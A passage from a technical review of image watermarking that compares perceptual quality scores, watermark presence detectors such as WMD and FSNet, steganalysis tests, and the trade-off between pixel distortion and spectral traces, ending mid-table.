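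The two versions of TrustMark in Souček and colleagues' table differ greatly in visibility, but their LPIPS values are nearly the same, at 0.0022 for TrustMark-Q and 0.0018 for TrustMark-P. TrustMark-Q's residual is almost twice as strong as TrustMark-P's, and its JND score is 1.66 against 0.19.

Kazempourradi and colleagues, using different pictures, also found a large difference between TrustMark-P and TrustMark-Q that barely shows up in LPIPS. LPIPS is 0.0024 for P and 0.0027 for Q, while FLIP rises from 0.024 to 0.040 and CVVDP falls from 9.97 to 9.48.

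The error for WAM is in the other direction. Its LPIPS is about sixteen times TrustMark-Q's, but its JND score is much lower, 0.95 against 1.66. Souček and colleagues describe TrustMark's artifacts as waves in flat areas and WAM's as strong changes confined to a few places. Strong local changes may affect the textures and shapes that LPIPS's object-recognition network responds to much more than gentle waves do, but none of these papers tests that explanation.

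### Colour shifts

A watermark can also show as a tint, which SSIM misses when it is computed only on brightness. PSNR includes the color change but doesn't account for how sensitive the eye is to it.

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MT-Mark*, describe a neural watermark for which they added CVVDP to the usual scores, because they consider PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS poor at registering subtle colour shifts. On photographs from the COCO collection, three methods compare as follows:

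| Method | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | CVVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark | 39.9 dB | 0.972 | 0.0138 | 9.59 |
| MBRS | 39.2 dB | 0.982 | 0.0180 | 9.70 |
| MT-Mark | 38.1 dB | 0.973 | 0.0085 | 9.88 |

PSNR and CVVDP rank MBRS, TrustMark and MT-Mark in opposite orders. Ge and colleagues printed the residuals of the best methods for a photograph of a tiger, and they were almost black and looked alike. But CVVDP's map of predicted differences had small spots on the fur and along the edges of the grass for MBRS and TrustMark, and almost none for MT-Mark.

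This is good evidence that CVVDP detects something the other scores do not, but weaker evidence that viewers would see it, because Ge and colleagues did not test viewers and used CVVDP itself to measure visibility. They also don't separate colour from brightness in the scores, so the spots might come from either.

Their results also show that a CVVDP ranking from one set of pictures may not carry over to another. On the COCO photographs, HiDDeN has a better CVVDP score than SSL, a method that hides its mark in the features of a pretrained network (9.11 against 8.81), even though HiDDeN's residual is nearly three times as strong. On the high-resolution photographs of the DIV2K collection, SSL has the better score, 8.96 against 8.58.

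### Scores for a picture without its original

A no-reference score, which rates a picture without comparing it to the original, might seem the better guide for viewers who never see the original. Abud and colleagues compared one such score, CLIP-IQA, with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS across the post-hoc methods in their benchmark.

The scores agree with each other on the extreme cases. StegaStamp, whose mark is strong, has the lowest PSNR and SSIM and the highest LPIPS. The scores disagree on other methods, such as DWT SVM, which has one of the worst LPIPS scores but a fairly good SSIM. Abud and colleagues think LPIPS is sensitive to changes in fine texture that SSIM averages away. That would fit the regular lattice of peaks DWT SVM leaves in the spectrum, which corresponds to a repeating pattern in the picture.

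Their measurements on attacked pictures show that CLIP-IQA scores can stay high even when a picture has changed a lot. Some attacks use an image generator to redraw the picture and destroy the watermark. The redrawn pictures have some of the best CLIP-IQA scores in the benchmark, although LPIPS shows that they differ a good deal from the originals. Rotating a picture makes its LPIPS score much worse but changes its CLIP-IQA score only a little, because the content is undamaged.

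CLIP-IQA therefore estimates whether a picture looks good, which is not quite the same as whether a watermark is visible. A faint ripple in a blue sky might be obvious to anyone looking for it but hardly affect how good the picture looks overall. The benchmark has no human judgments, so it can show that the scores measure different things but not which one matches what viewers see.

### The case for FLIP

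Kazempourradi and colleagues preferred FLIP to PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS because those three summarise an average difference. A watermark is often a structured pattern, which people notice in flat regions or when they switch between the original and watermarked versions. The researchers also added CVVDP because it models colour vision and the display.

The argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it on viewers, and FLIP isn't among the scores in Souček and colleagues' table. FLIP and CVVDP also rank some methods differently. RivaGAN has the worst FLIP of all 25 configurations, 0.077, more than twice that of Video Seal at strength 0.2 (0.034). But its CVVDP is slightly better than Video Seal's, 9.85 against 9.82, so at most one of the two scores can be right about which mark is easier to see.

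### Which score suits which mark

When choosing a score, the kind of mark matters more than the score's average correlation with what viewers see. For faint residuals spread over the whole picture, like InvisMark's, SSIM is misleading and CVVDP agrees best with predicted visibility. For small, strong artifacts, PSNR and SSIM are the least reliable. LPIPS ranked the one clear example correctly, but a map of the largest errors would probably help more than any average. For waves in flat areas, LPIPS is unreliable, while FLIP and CVVDP distinguished the two versions of TrustMark. For tints, CVVDP is the most plausible choice, though nobody has yet checked it against viewers of tinted watermarks.

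CVVDP is the best single score if a developer can compute only one, but the evidence for that is one table of nine methods and a private model of viewers. Published human judgments of individual marked pictures, alongside their scores, would make the evidence stronger. Researchers could then test whether a score identifies the particular logos, skies and greyscale photographs in which people see the mark. The comparisons here can't be used to test that because they compare averages.

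## Whether software can detect a watermark that viewers cannot see, and whether that matters

Image-quality scores estimate what people notice, but software can detect patterns that people don't see and the scores don't reflect. A watermark's own decoder does this by design. A presence detector tries to tell whether an image is watermarked without using the decoder, and often without knowing the watermarking method. Two research groups have built presence detectors for images, called WMD (2024) and FSNet (2026).

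### A detector that needs only clean images

*Finding needles in a haystack* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes WMD (WaterMark Detector), which takes a suspect collection, in which some images may carry watermarks, and a reference collection of similar images known to be clean. Users don't need to label the suspect images or know which watermark to look for.

A small neural network $f$ gives every image a score. Training pushes the scores of the reference images down and those of the suspect images up. If a share $m$ of the suspect images is marked and the rest resemble the reference images, the quantity that training minimises is, on average,

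$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[f]-\Big((1-m)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[f]+m\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{marked}}[f]\Big)=m\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{marked}}[f]\Big)$$

The clean images cancel out, so the network can improve only by scoring marked images higher than clean ones. But when 5% of the images are marked, the useful signal is only a twentieth of its full strength, and the network may memorise individual images instead.

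Pan and colleagues add two remedies. They weight the loss toward the reference images with the highest scores, while weighting all suspect images equally. They also periodically discard the lowest-scoring suspect images, which raises the share of marked images among those left, and restart the network from scratch.

The measure of success is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each suspect collection held 10,000 images, 5% of them marked, and each reference collection held another 10,000 of the same kind. The table gives the range over three image sources. DctDwtSvd is a classical method that works on wavelet and cosine coefficients, and Stable Signature adjusts the last part of an image generator so that every image it produces is marked.

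| Watermark | AUC, one method in the collection | AUC, several methods mixed |
|---|---|---|
| DctDwtSvd | 0.955–0.968 | 0.898–0.911 |
| HiDDeN | 0.944–0.954 | 0.834–0.844 |
| Stable Signature | 0.932–0.941 | 0.822–0.831 |
| StegaStamp | 0.889–0.936 | 0.779–0.826 |
| LSB | 0.837–0.852 | 0.715–0.732 |
| Tree-Ring | 0.811–0.823 | 0.701–0.713 |

With one method in the collection, 11 of the 18 results are above 0.9, and every mixed result is above 0.7. Six existing tools for finding visible watermarks, anomalies or tampered training data scored between 0.508 and 0.522 on DctDwtSvd.

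For the post-hoc marks, Pan and colleagues split each image source at random and resized everything to 256 by 256 pixels, so the watermark was the only obvious systematic difference between the two collections. Their results are therefore fairly direct evidence that software can find it. The strength of a mark does not predict how easily software finds it. StegaStamp leaves a much stronger residual than HiDDeN in Abud and colleagues' benchmark, yet WMD found HiDDeN more easily.

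WMD needs clean reference images that resemble the marked ones. With marked ImageNet photographs, its AUC was 0.957 when the reference images came from COCO, another collection of everyday photographs, but 0.612 when they were celebrity faces and 0.632 when they were pictures of cars. The network learns whatever separates the two collections, and with a poorly matched reference that is mostly the subject matter.

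Some of the figures contradict one another. For StegaStamp on ImageNet, WMD reportedly catches 81.9% of marked images when it wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, but 90% when it wrongly flags only 8.2%. Allowing more false alarms can't reduce the number of marks caught. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, AUC falls by exactly 0.110 between the single-method and the mixed collection. Separate training runs would not normally differ by the same amount to three decimal places, so the mixed results deserve less trust than the single-method ones.

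### A detector trained on other watermarks

FSNet, the detector in *AWPD*, tests whether a single image contains a watermark and needs no reference collection. It is designed to amplify high frequencies, which ordinary image-recognition networks tend to discard as noise.

FSNet first applies a cosine transform to the image and multiplies each coefficient by a learned weight:

$$\hat X = X\odot M$$

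$X$ contains the coefficients and $M$ the weights, which let every frequency through until training adjusts them. FSNet turns the result back into pixels, adds it to the original image and passes the sum to ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. A second module, deeper in the network, measures the strength of several frequency components in each channel and gives more weight to the channels where those strengths are unusual.

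The developers built a data set of 94,000 marked and 96,000 clean images, with nine kinds of watermark. They trained FSNet on eight kinds and tested it on the ninth, which simulates using a detector on an unfamiliar watermark. They repeated this for each kind, with equal numbers of marked and clean images, and ran the same test on a plain ResNet-50 without the frequency modules. In the table, Patchwork is a classical method that makes small brightness changes to chosen pairs of pixels, and DWT and DCT are simple wavelet and cosine methods.

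| Unseen watermark | FSNet accuracy | Plain ResNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| DWT | 0.945 | 0.721 |
| DCT | 0.931 | 0.979 |
| StegaStamp | 0.915 | 0.828 |
| Stable Signature | 0.901 | 0.935 |
| SynthID | 0.894 | 0.845 |
| Tree-Ring | 0.859 | 0.764 |
| LSB | 0.594 | 0.549 |
| Patchwork | 0.587 | 0.544 |

### Whether FSNet relies on the spectrum

FSNet averages 0.846 over the nine kinds and the plain ResNet 0.794. The frequency modules help most with DWT, but the plain network does better on DCT marks, which are a pattern in the cosine coefficients. A network can find such a mark without being given the spectrum, since the pixels contain the same information and the network can learn its own filters for fine detail.

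The developers also removed FSNet's parts one at a time. Replacing the learned weights with a fixed filter lowered accuracy on all nine kinds, by 2.3 points on average. Using one frequency instead of several in the second module lowered the average to 0.793, no better than the plain ResNet. This suggests that the frequency modules account for about five points of accuracy.

The supplement to *AWPD* shows that the trained weights $M$ are small for low frequencies and large for middle and high ones. That fits the developers' explanation, but FSNet adds the filtered image back to the original, so the low frequencies still reach the rest of the network. The developers do not report a more direct test, such as removing the fine detail from the test images and checking whether accuracy drops sharply.

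Another experiment suggests that the detector's accuracy comes partly from training on similar watermarking methods. When the developers left both DCT and DWT out of the training set, accuracy on both fell, and the same happened with HiDDeN and StegaStamp.

A detector can also succeed by picking up a difference unrelated to the watermark, such as a trace of resizing. The supplement says that all marked images were resized to 256 by 256 pixels but does not say how the clean images reached that size. If the two groups were resized differently, their fine detail would differ. However, if all the marked images carried such a trace, FSNet would have detected LSB and Patchwork as well, and it did little better than chance on both.

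The worry is more serious for the three methods tied to image generators. Tree-Ring images started at 400 by 400 pixels before the developers shrank them, which is not true of most other images. Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and SynthID also appear only on AI-generated pictures, whereas fewer than a third of the clean images are AI-generated. If the clean test images came at random from the whole clean pool, a program that flagged every AI-generated picture would score 84% on SynthID without detecting any watermark. The developers say they drew clean images from matching sources, which would prevent this, but they don't list the sources for each test.

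The SynthID data have two further problems. All 2,000 SynthID images came from one Google generator, Imagen 4 Fast, with no unmarked images from that generator for comparison, so the watermark's traces cannot be separated from the generator's. The data set's AI-generated images also include output from Gemini 3, which Google marks with SynthID too. If any Gemini images are among the "clean" ones, they are mislabeled.

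The images labeled Tree-Ring may not contain a Tree-Ring watermark. The supplement describes training an encoder and a decoder for 300 epochs on a 32-bit message, but Tree-Ring has no encoder to train because it puts the watermark in the initial noise. The listed cropping and dropout settings also match those that Pan and colleagues give for HiDDeN. The 0.859 is therefore weak evidence about Tree-Ring, and WMD's AUC of about 0.82 is a better guide.

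FSNet's most convincing results are for HiDDeN, StegaStamp and DWT, because those marks appear on the same mix of photographs, art and generated images as the LSB and Patchwork marks.

### Scores that cannot both be right

*AWPD* also reports an F1 score for each test, which combines the share of marks that FSNet caught with the share of its flags that were correct. On a balanced test set, accuracy $a$ limits the possible F1. If $t$ is the share of marked images that the detector catches, then

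$$F_1=\frac{t}{1+t-a},\qquad \frac{2a-1}{a}\le F_1\le\frac{1}{2-a}$$

F1 is at its lower limit when the detector raises no false alarms, and at its upper limit when it catches every mark. For LSB, an accuracy of 0.594 requires an F1 of at least 0.316, but the reported F1 is 0.268. For Stable Signature, an accuracy of 0.901 allows an F1 of at most 0.910, but the reported F1 is 0.925. The F1 scores for DWT, HiDDeN and StegaStamp are also outside their limits, so five of the nine pairs of accuracy and F1 are impossible.

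Averaging F1 over the marked and clean classes would not explain this, because on a balanced set that average cannot exceed the accuracy. The test sets may not have been balanced, or the two scores may come from different runs. Most of the gaps are small, so FSNet probably detects many unfamiliar marks, but differences of a point or two between it and other networks mean little.

### What a flag is worth when few images carry a mark

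Half the images in FSNet's tests carried a watermark. In most real collections the share is much smaller, and false alarms then outnumber correct flags. If a share $\pi$ of images is marked, the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean images, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

FSNet's accuracy on SynthID is 89.4%. If it errs equally often on marked and clean images, it flags marked images at a rate of $t=0.894$ and clean images at a rate of $f=0.106$. Among 10,000 images of which 100 are marked, it would flag about 89 marked images and 1,049 clean ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

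WMD has the same problem when 5% of the images are watermarked, as in its own tests. With DctDwtSvd on ImageNet and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detects 469 of the 500 watermarked images but also flags 950 clean ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

Gowal and colleagues consider AUC too coarse because it covers all false-alarm rates, while they care about rates far below 1%. They compare SynthID-O with its rivals at 0.1%. If one image in 100 were marked, and a detector caught 89.4% of marks at that rate, 90% of the images it flagged would be marked. Neither WMD's nor FSNet's developers report results at a rate that low.

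The rarity of watermarked images matters much less when testing whether one source marks its images. If a detector is 89.4% accurate and its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine images from that source would be right 99.9% of the time. Errors on images from one generator are probably related, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a detector that is nearly useless for screening the web could reveal whether a particular image service uses a watermark.

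### Why a missed LSB mark is not a hidden one

FSNet's accuracy of 0.594 on LSB does not mean that LSB marks are hard to detect. Its developers attribute the failure to the way neural networks rescale their inputs, which makes a change of one grey level hard to distinguish from the picture's own variation. They attribute the Patchwork result to how few pixels that method changes, but their version of Patchwork can change up to 6,400 pixels, about a tenth of a 256 by 256 image, by five levels each in the blue channel.

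Resizing may explain both failures better. The supplement says that marked images were "ultimately" resized. If they were resized after embedding, this would have scrambled the lowest bits of the pixel values and left little of the LSB mark to detect.

Steganalysis, the study of how to detect hidden messages, has had tests for this kind of embedding for decades. Overwriting the last binary digit can turn a value of 100 into 101 or the reverse, but never into 99. Values therefore swap only within fixed pairs. If a picture has 1,000 pixels with the value 100 and 700 with the value 101, filling the last digits with random bits leaves about 850 of each. Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann published a test based on this in 1999. With $n_j$ as the number of pixels with value $j$ and $m_k$ as the average count within pair $k$, it computes

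$$\chi^2=\sum_k\frac{(n_{2k}-m_k)^2}{m_k}$$

An ordinary photograph usually gives a large total, so a total close to what chance alone would produce suggests somebody has overwritten the last digits.

The LSB mark in FSNet's data set is even easier to detect if nothing has altered the image since embedding. The developers repeated the same 32 bits across the whole blue channel, so the last bit of every blue value matches the one 32 places later. In an ordinary photograph, the two match about half the time.

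Pan and colleagues note that steganalysis detectors are usually trained on labelled examples of one embedding method and then used to look for that same method. WMD has neither labelled examples nor a known method to look for, yet it reached an AUC of about 0.84 on LSB marks. Because a specialised test has more information to work with, a general detector's failure to find a watermark is weak evidence that a specialised test would also miss it.

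### Whether the presence of a watermark should be secret

Zhang and colleagues want a clean spectrum partly for security, since an attacker who does not suspect a watermark has no reason to attack it. They do not measure how much protection this gives.

Gowal and colleagues see less need for secrecy. Steganography fails once somebody notices that there is a message, but a company that labels AI-generated images may not mind the public knowing about the label. Google announced SynthID in August 2023, and other companies have also announced plans to mark their output. The security analysis by Gowal and colleagues focuses on what an attacker can obtain, such as the decoder, the secret keys or pairs of marked and unmarked images.

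The two positions suit different uses. A network's owner who wants to catch copiers, as in Zhang and colleagues' case, benefits if the copiers don't know about the mark. A provider subject to the EU's marking duty cannot rely on the mark being unknown, because anyone can assume that its images carry one.

Other researchers want watermarks that nobody can detect without the key, for reasons other than security. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) gives two. Some users, such as students who use a generator for class, will avoid one whose output others can recognise. Companies also put so much effort into their models that they would probably reject any observable change in the output. *CLUE-MARK* (2024) makes a similar argument about quality and notes that standard steganalysis can detect Tree-Ring marks.

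Their definition comes from cryptography. A watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient program $A$ that lacks the key,

$$\big|\Pr[A(x_w)=1]-\Pr[A(x)=1]\big|\approx 0$$

where $x_w$ is a marked output and $x$ an unmarked one. FSNet's accuracy on SynthID would correspond to a gap of 0.79, if the confounds above did not inflate it.

The definition also covers quality. One possible $A$ computes a no-reference score such as CLIP-IQA and returns 1 whenever the score is above some threshold. If the watermark is undetectable, marked and unmarked images must pass that threshold equally often, and the same holds for every other score that a program can compute from the image alone. This is a much stronger guarantee than a high PSNR, but it concerns the generator's output as a whole, and anyone who has the original can still measure the residual of a post-hoc watermark.

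The papers on both presence detectors take the opposite view and consider detection a benefit. Pan and colleagues want to help people keep copyrighted and AI-generated pictures out of training data, and to discourage unauthorised watermarking. The FSNet paper proposes its detector as a first filter for copyright protection, because a platform without the right decoder cannot tell whether a picture carries an owner's mark.

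A detector that reports only that a watermark is present does not identify the picture's owner, and the mark could equally mean that a generator made the picture. The absence of a watermark does not make a picture free to use. When watermarks are rare, most flags are wrong, so a platform would need a second check before acting on any of them.

### How watermarks change the verdicts of AI-image detectors

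A watermark's spectral trace can also affect software that isn't designed to detect watermarks. Many detectors of AI-generated images rely on faint traces that generators leave, and a watermark may disturb those traces.

Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, tested nine detectors on real faces and on faces that software had swapped, altered or created. On average, the detectors caught 43.1% of the unmarked fakes, but only 38.0% of the same fakes marked with MBRS and 37.5% of those marked with SepMark, both neural watermarks. MBRS lowered the catch rate of all nine detectors, and SepMark lowered it for eight. The two marks reduced the average by similar amounts even though SepMark's residual is almost twice as strong, at 38.5 dB PSNR against 44.3 dB for MBRS.

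Wu and colleagues suggest that the marks overlap with the traces of forgery. The effect is modest compared with that of ordinary processing, since JPEG compression cut the average for unmarked fakes to 21.8%. The detectors were also poor to begin with, missing more than half of the fakes.

The researchers then reversed this effect with AdvMark, which retrains a watermark embedder with an extra loss that rewards it when a detector gives the correct verdict on the marked image. When the embedders were retrained using three of the detectors, the average catch rate of the other six rose from 44% without a mark to 63% with MBRS and 69.5% with SepMark. Retraining lowered the PSNR of MBRS from 44.3 to 37.4 dB, but that of SepMark by only 0.3 dB.

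Newer evidence on deployed watermarks is limited. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini recognised faces that it had generated itself. Gemini labelled all of them AI-generated, with or without SynthID, so its success rate could not show whether the watermark helped. Its confidence scores shifted slightly (p = 0.0455) when the researchers neutralised SynthID and left the visible logo in place, but that p-value and the reported effect size imply a sample of only about 50 images.

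In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), OpenAI's check found SynthID in 36 of 200 images from its generator GPT-Image-2 and in none of 200 real photographs. Many of the generated images were made before OpenAI had finished introducing the watermark. Among the generated images, the presence of SynthID correlated negatively with detection by other tools. The researchers expected this because most of the images had no watermark, but a low share of marked images does not by itself make a correlation negative. Marked images may have been harder for the other tools to detect, as in Wu and colleagues' tests, though with only 36 marked images the correlation could also be due to chance.

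Watermarks can cause a different problem when they are present in the training data of a detector for fakes. *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) compared two detectors of synthetic speech that differed only in whether the fake recordings they were trained on carried a watermark. The detector trained on watermarked fakes learned to treat the watermark as proof of a fake. It flagged 58% of genuine recordings with the watermark added as fake, against 0.3% for the other detector. It also missed 80% of fakes without a watermark, against 37%.

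A commercial speech detector had part of the same flaw. Adding one common watermark to 100 genuine clips raised the number it classified as fake from 4 to 13. The vendor confirmed that the detector's training data contained many recordings with that watermark. The detector still caught nearly all fakes without a watermark.

Müller and Debus removed the shortcut by adding the watermark to a copy of every training recording, both genuine and fake, so that it no longer distinguished the two. An image detector trained on Google's output could learn the same shortcut from SynthID. To apply the remedy, its developers would have to add SynthID to ordinary photographs, but only Google and its partners have an encoder.

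## Whether lowering one kind of distortion raises the other

Making a watermark fainter by the same factor everywhere reduces both its pixel distortion and its spectral trace. But the watermark must stay strong enough for a decoder to read, so the developer has to choose where to put the remaining energy. A choice that scores well on one measure may score badly on another.

### Equal pixel error, different spectra

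Take again two residuals with a PSNR of 48.1 dB, random noise and a single cosine wave with an amplitude of √2, this time on a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. In the noise, the pixels' contributions to each Fourier coefficient have unrelated phases and mostly cancel, which leaves a typical size of $\sqrt{512\times512}=512$. In the cosine they all line up at the wave's frequency and its mirror image, and give two peaks about 362 times as high:

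$$|R_{\text{cosine}}|=\frac{512\times512\times\sqrt2}{2}\approx185{,}000$$

Whether the peaks stand out depends on the photograph underneath. If the idealised photograph used earlier is 512 pixels wide and its brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, a wave with $f$ cycles across the picture has a coefficient of about

$$|X(f)|\approx\frac{2{,}200{,}000}{f}$$

At about 12 cycles, the cosine's peak is as high as the picture's own coefficients around it. A coarser wave's peak is hidden among them. A wave with 128 cycles, whose stripes repeat every four pixels, has a peak almost eleven times as high as the coefficients around it.

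A program that searches every frequency for a watermark also has to allow for chance outliers. The picture has about 131,000 independent coefficients, and if they vary like random noise, the largest is about 3.5 times the typical size. The cosine exceeds that level from about 42 cycles upwards, or stripes of 12 pixels and finer. Splitting the energy of the 128-cycle wave among ten waves of similar frequency would bring each one just below that level without changing the PSNR. The noise residual is undetectable at every frequency in a single picture, since even the photograph's finest coefficients are about 17 times as large.

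The opposite extreme is the small, strong mark described earlier, which changes 1% of the pixels by ten levels and has the same PSNR. If the changes go up or down at random within one patch of 51 by 51 pixels, the coefficients are all around 512, as flat a spectrum as the noise has, however visible the patch is. David Donoho and Philip Stark proved in 1989 that a signal can't be concentrated in both descriptions at once. For an image, the number of changed pixels and the number of nonzero Fourier coefficients satisfy

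$$n_{\text{pixels}}\times n_{\text{coefficients}}\ge N^2$$

Concentrating a watermark's residual in fewer pixels spreads out its spectrum, and concentrating its spectrum in fewer frequencies spreads the residual over more pixels. This trade-off limits only how concentrated the residual can be in both at once. Noise is spread out across both pixels and frequencies and does well on both kinds of measure, so staying close to the original pixels does not in itself conflict with keeping a clean spectrum. However, faint, fine-grained noise is easy to destroy.

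### Which changes people can see

Fine detail is an attractive place to hide a watermark because people see it poorly. Watson (1993), in *DCT quantization matrices visually optimized for individual images*, modeled this for the cosine coefficients in JPEG's eight-by-eight blocks. The model starts from a measured threshold $t$ for each of the 64 coefficients, the smallest change that people can see. Of the five coefficients whose thresholds he plots, the finest diagonal pattern has the highest threshold and a gentle gradient across the block has the lowest. At his viewing distance of 32 pixels per degree, their frequencies are about 20 and 2 cycles per degree. A uniform shift of the whole block is harder to see than the gentle gradient, so sensitivity does not always increase as patterns get coarser.

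The picture itself changes the thresholds. Brightness can vary them by a factor of about three within one picture. Texture matters too, because a strong pattern hides a weak one of the same kind in the same place. Watson writes the raised threshold for a coefficient of size $c$ as

$$m=\max\left(t,\;|c|^{0.7}\,t^{0.3}\right)$$

With $t=2$, a coefficient near zero can change by 2 before the change becomes noticeable, and a coefficient of 100 can change by 31. Dividing each error by $m$ gives its size in just-noticeable differences.

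Many errors below the threshold can still be visible together. Watson pools the errors $d_k$ over all blocks $k$ with an exponent of about 4:

$$p=\Big(\sum_k d_k^4\Big)^{1/4}$$

Suppose a watermark changes a coefficient of 100 by 10 in every block of a 512 by 512 picture. Each change is about 0.32 of its threshold, but over 4,096 blocks they pool to 2.6, well above 1. Similarly, Watson found that when compressing a standard test picture, keeping the pooled error at 1 required rounding steps between a third and a seventh of the size that would keep each individual error below its threshold.

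### What compression removes

JPEG divides each coefficient by a step and rounds to a whole number, so the error is at most half a step. Steps of $2t$ therefore keep each error at or below $t$, the visibility threshold for a flat background. This helps compression but can erase a watermark in fine detail. For example, $t=2$ gives a step of 4. If a coefficient for fine detail is zero and the watermark adds 1.5, the change is invisible, and rounding sets the coefficient back to zero.

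Changing a large coefficient from 100 to 110 is far below the masked threshold of 31, but it shifts the rounded value by two or three steps, so the mark survives. In general, a compressor tuned to human vision removes changes people would not notice, including a watermark hidden in the fine detail of smooth areas.

In practice, compression goes past the threshold. When Watson set the pooled error to 4, the test picture compressed to 0.72 bits per pixel, and the method set 36 of the 64 quantization steps to 255, the largest value JPEG allows. Any coefficient below about 127 at those frequencies rounds to zero.

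### Hiding the mark in the strongest coefficients

In *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia* (1996), Cox, Kilian and colleagues argued that a watermark has to go into the perceptually significant parts of an image, even though changes there can damage its appearance, because an attacker who destroys those parts also ruins the picture. Podilchuk and Delp likewise observe in their survey that a mark in the insignificant parts is easy to remove.

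The longer journal version, *Secure Spread Spectrum Watermarking for Multimedia* (1997), sets out the method. It applies a cosine transform to the whole picture, takes the 1,000 largest coefficients apart from the mean, and changes each in proportion to its size:

$$v_i'=v_i\,(1+0.1\,w_i)$$

The $w_i$ are random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and together they are the watermark. To check a suspect picture, the owner uses the original to recover an estimate $w^*$ and computes

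$$\mathrm{sim}=\frac{w^*\cdot w}{\sqrt{w^*\cdot w^*}}$$

For an unrelated picture, the detection result behaves like a random number with standard deviation 1. For an undamaged marked picture, it is about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32. Small changes to each coefficient are enough, because the evidence adds up over all of them. The mark was still detectable after JPEG compression heavy enough to visibly damage the test picture. Detection requires the original picture, which is a serious limitation that modern decoders don't have.

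This design increases pixel error. If the 1,000 coefficients hold 60% of the variance in an idealised picture of 256 by 256 pixels with a standard deviation of 50 levels, a typical change of 10% gives a mean squared error of 15. That is a PSNR of about 36 dB, which is poor by current standards. PSNR is lower if the coefficients hold a larger share of the variance.

The spectrum, however, barely changes. Each marked coefficient's energy rises by 1% on average, while the total energy of 1,000 such coefficients varies by more than 4% by chance. Putting the same residual energy into the picture's top octave instead would give the same PSNR but raise that octave's energy by about 4%. That octave has about 19,000 independent coefficients, so its total energy varies by only 0.7% by chance. A program could detect the rise if it had a good estimate of how much fine detail to expect, for example from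 many similar pictures, because real photographs differ a lot in their fine detail.

At equal PSNR, moving a mark from fine to coarse detail makes it harder for software to find and easier to read after compression. But it also makes the mark easier to see, because viewers are more sensitive to coarser patterns. Strong coefficients allow larger changes, and developers who want robustness will tend to make them, which lowers PSNR.

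### The middle band as a compromise

Many methods embed the watermark in the middle frequencies. *Of-SemWat* (2025) describes a method that hides text in generated images by changing the strengths of mid-frequency Fourier coefficients in the brightness channel. Its developers consider changes at low frequencies too visible, while image processing often degrades high frequencies. The method spreads each bit over many coefficients and shuffles them with a secret key, so the bits' positions within the band aren't predictable.

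Shuffling doesn't hide the band itself. If a method always uses the same ring of frequencies, the average energy in that ring goes up, whatever the message. How noticeable this is depends on the strength of the mark and how many pictures an observer can average.

Stable Signature's watermark energy sits at high frequencies because the method retrains the part of the image generator that adds fine detail. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports this frequency pattern and gives it as the reason for the method's relatively low robustness to JPEG. Software could still detect the watermark despite its high frequencies, as the presence detector WMD found it with an AUC above 0.93. The alternative in the 2025 paper steers the generator towards pictures that an existing decoder accepts as marked, which spreads the watermark's energy over the whole spectrum.

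### What a JND map does to the spectrum

A developer can also choose where in the picture the energy goes. Souček and colleagues do this by multiplying their pattern by a JND map. Multiplication in pixels blends the two spectra by a convolution:

$$R(u,v)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{a,b}W(a,b)\,M(u-a,\,v-b)$$

Here $W$ is the transform of the pattern and $M$ is the transform of the map. If the pattern is a single cosine, $W$ has only two nonzero coefficients, and the residual's spectrum is two copies of the map's spectrum, centred on the cosine's frequency and its mirror image. Each sharp peak therefore spreads into neighbouring frequencies, in a shape that depends on the picture.

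The peak doesn't disappear. A JND map is never negative, so its own largest coefficient is the one at zero frequency, which is proportional to its average. The highest point of each copy stays at the wave's frequency. For a fine wave unrelated to the map, the share of the residual's energy left in the two peaks is

$$\frac{(\text{average of } m)^2}{\text{average of } m^2}$$

where $m$ is the map's value at each pixel. Take the two values computed earlier for WAM's map, 3 in a flat grey area and 51 at an edge, and suppose edges cover 10% of the picture. The average is 7.8 and the average square is 268, so 23% of the energy stays in the peaks. At equal PSNR, the map cuts the height of the 185,000 peak by about half, to 88,000. With 128 cycles across the picture, that is still five times the size of the photograph's own coefficients. A grid artifact under a JND map similarly keeps its positions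 and becomes lower and blurrier.

The map does more against software that examines a picture patch by patch. Suppose a residual has an RMS error of two levels everywhere. The energy of the fine detail rises from 1 to 5 in a smooth patch where that detail varies by one level, and from 100 to 104 in a textured patch where it varies by ten. Moving the mark out of the smooth patch hides it from viewers and software in much the same way, because the picture's own texture covers it. Modern steganography, which aims to avoid detection by software, also favours textured areas.

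*Where is the Watermark?* (2025) describes a method in which a longer embedding interval makes the mark more robust but can make it visible in areas of low entropy, where pixel values vary little. The method therefore marks only blocks whose entropy is above the picture's median, which leaves half of the blocks unmarked. This may not be enough in a logo or a nearly uniform picture, because the median is itself low and some smooth blocks will be above it.

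### What the averaged spectra show

Abud and colleagues made the widest comparison of real methods. Their averaged spectra show an X for DCT CAISS, a lattice for DWT SVM, rings for StegaStamp and almost nothing for four neural methods. FIN and CIN, two methods built on invertible networks, left faint, fine dots. A lattice comes from a pattern that repeats in the picture. For example, a pattern that repeats every eight pixels on a 512-pixel image can have energy only at multiples of 64 cycles per image.

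The table lists some of these shapes alongside the image-quality results. The decibel figures and JND scores come from Souček and colleagues' tests on generated images, and the other entries come from Abud and colleagues.

| Method | Averaged spectrum | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | Rings, middle to high frequencies | Worst PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS |
| DWT SVM | Regular lattice | Among the worst LPIPS, fairly good SSIM |
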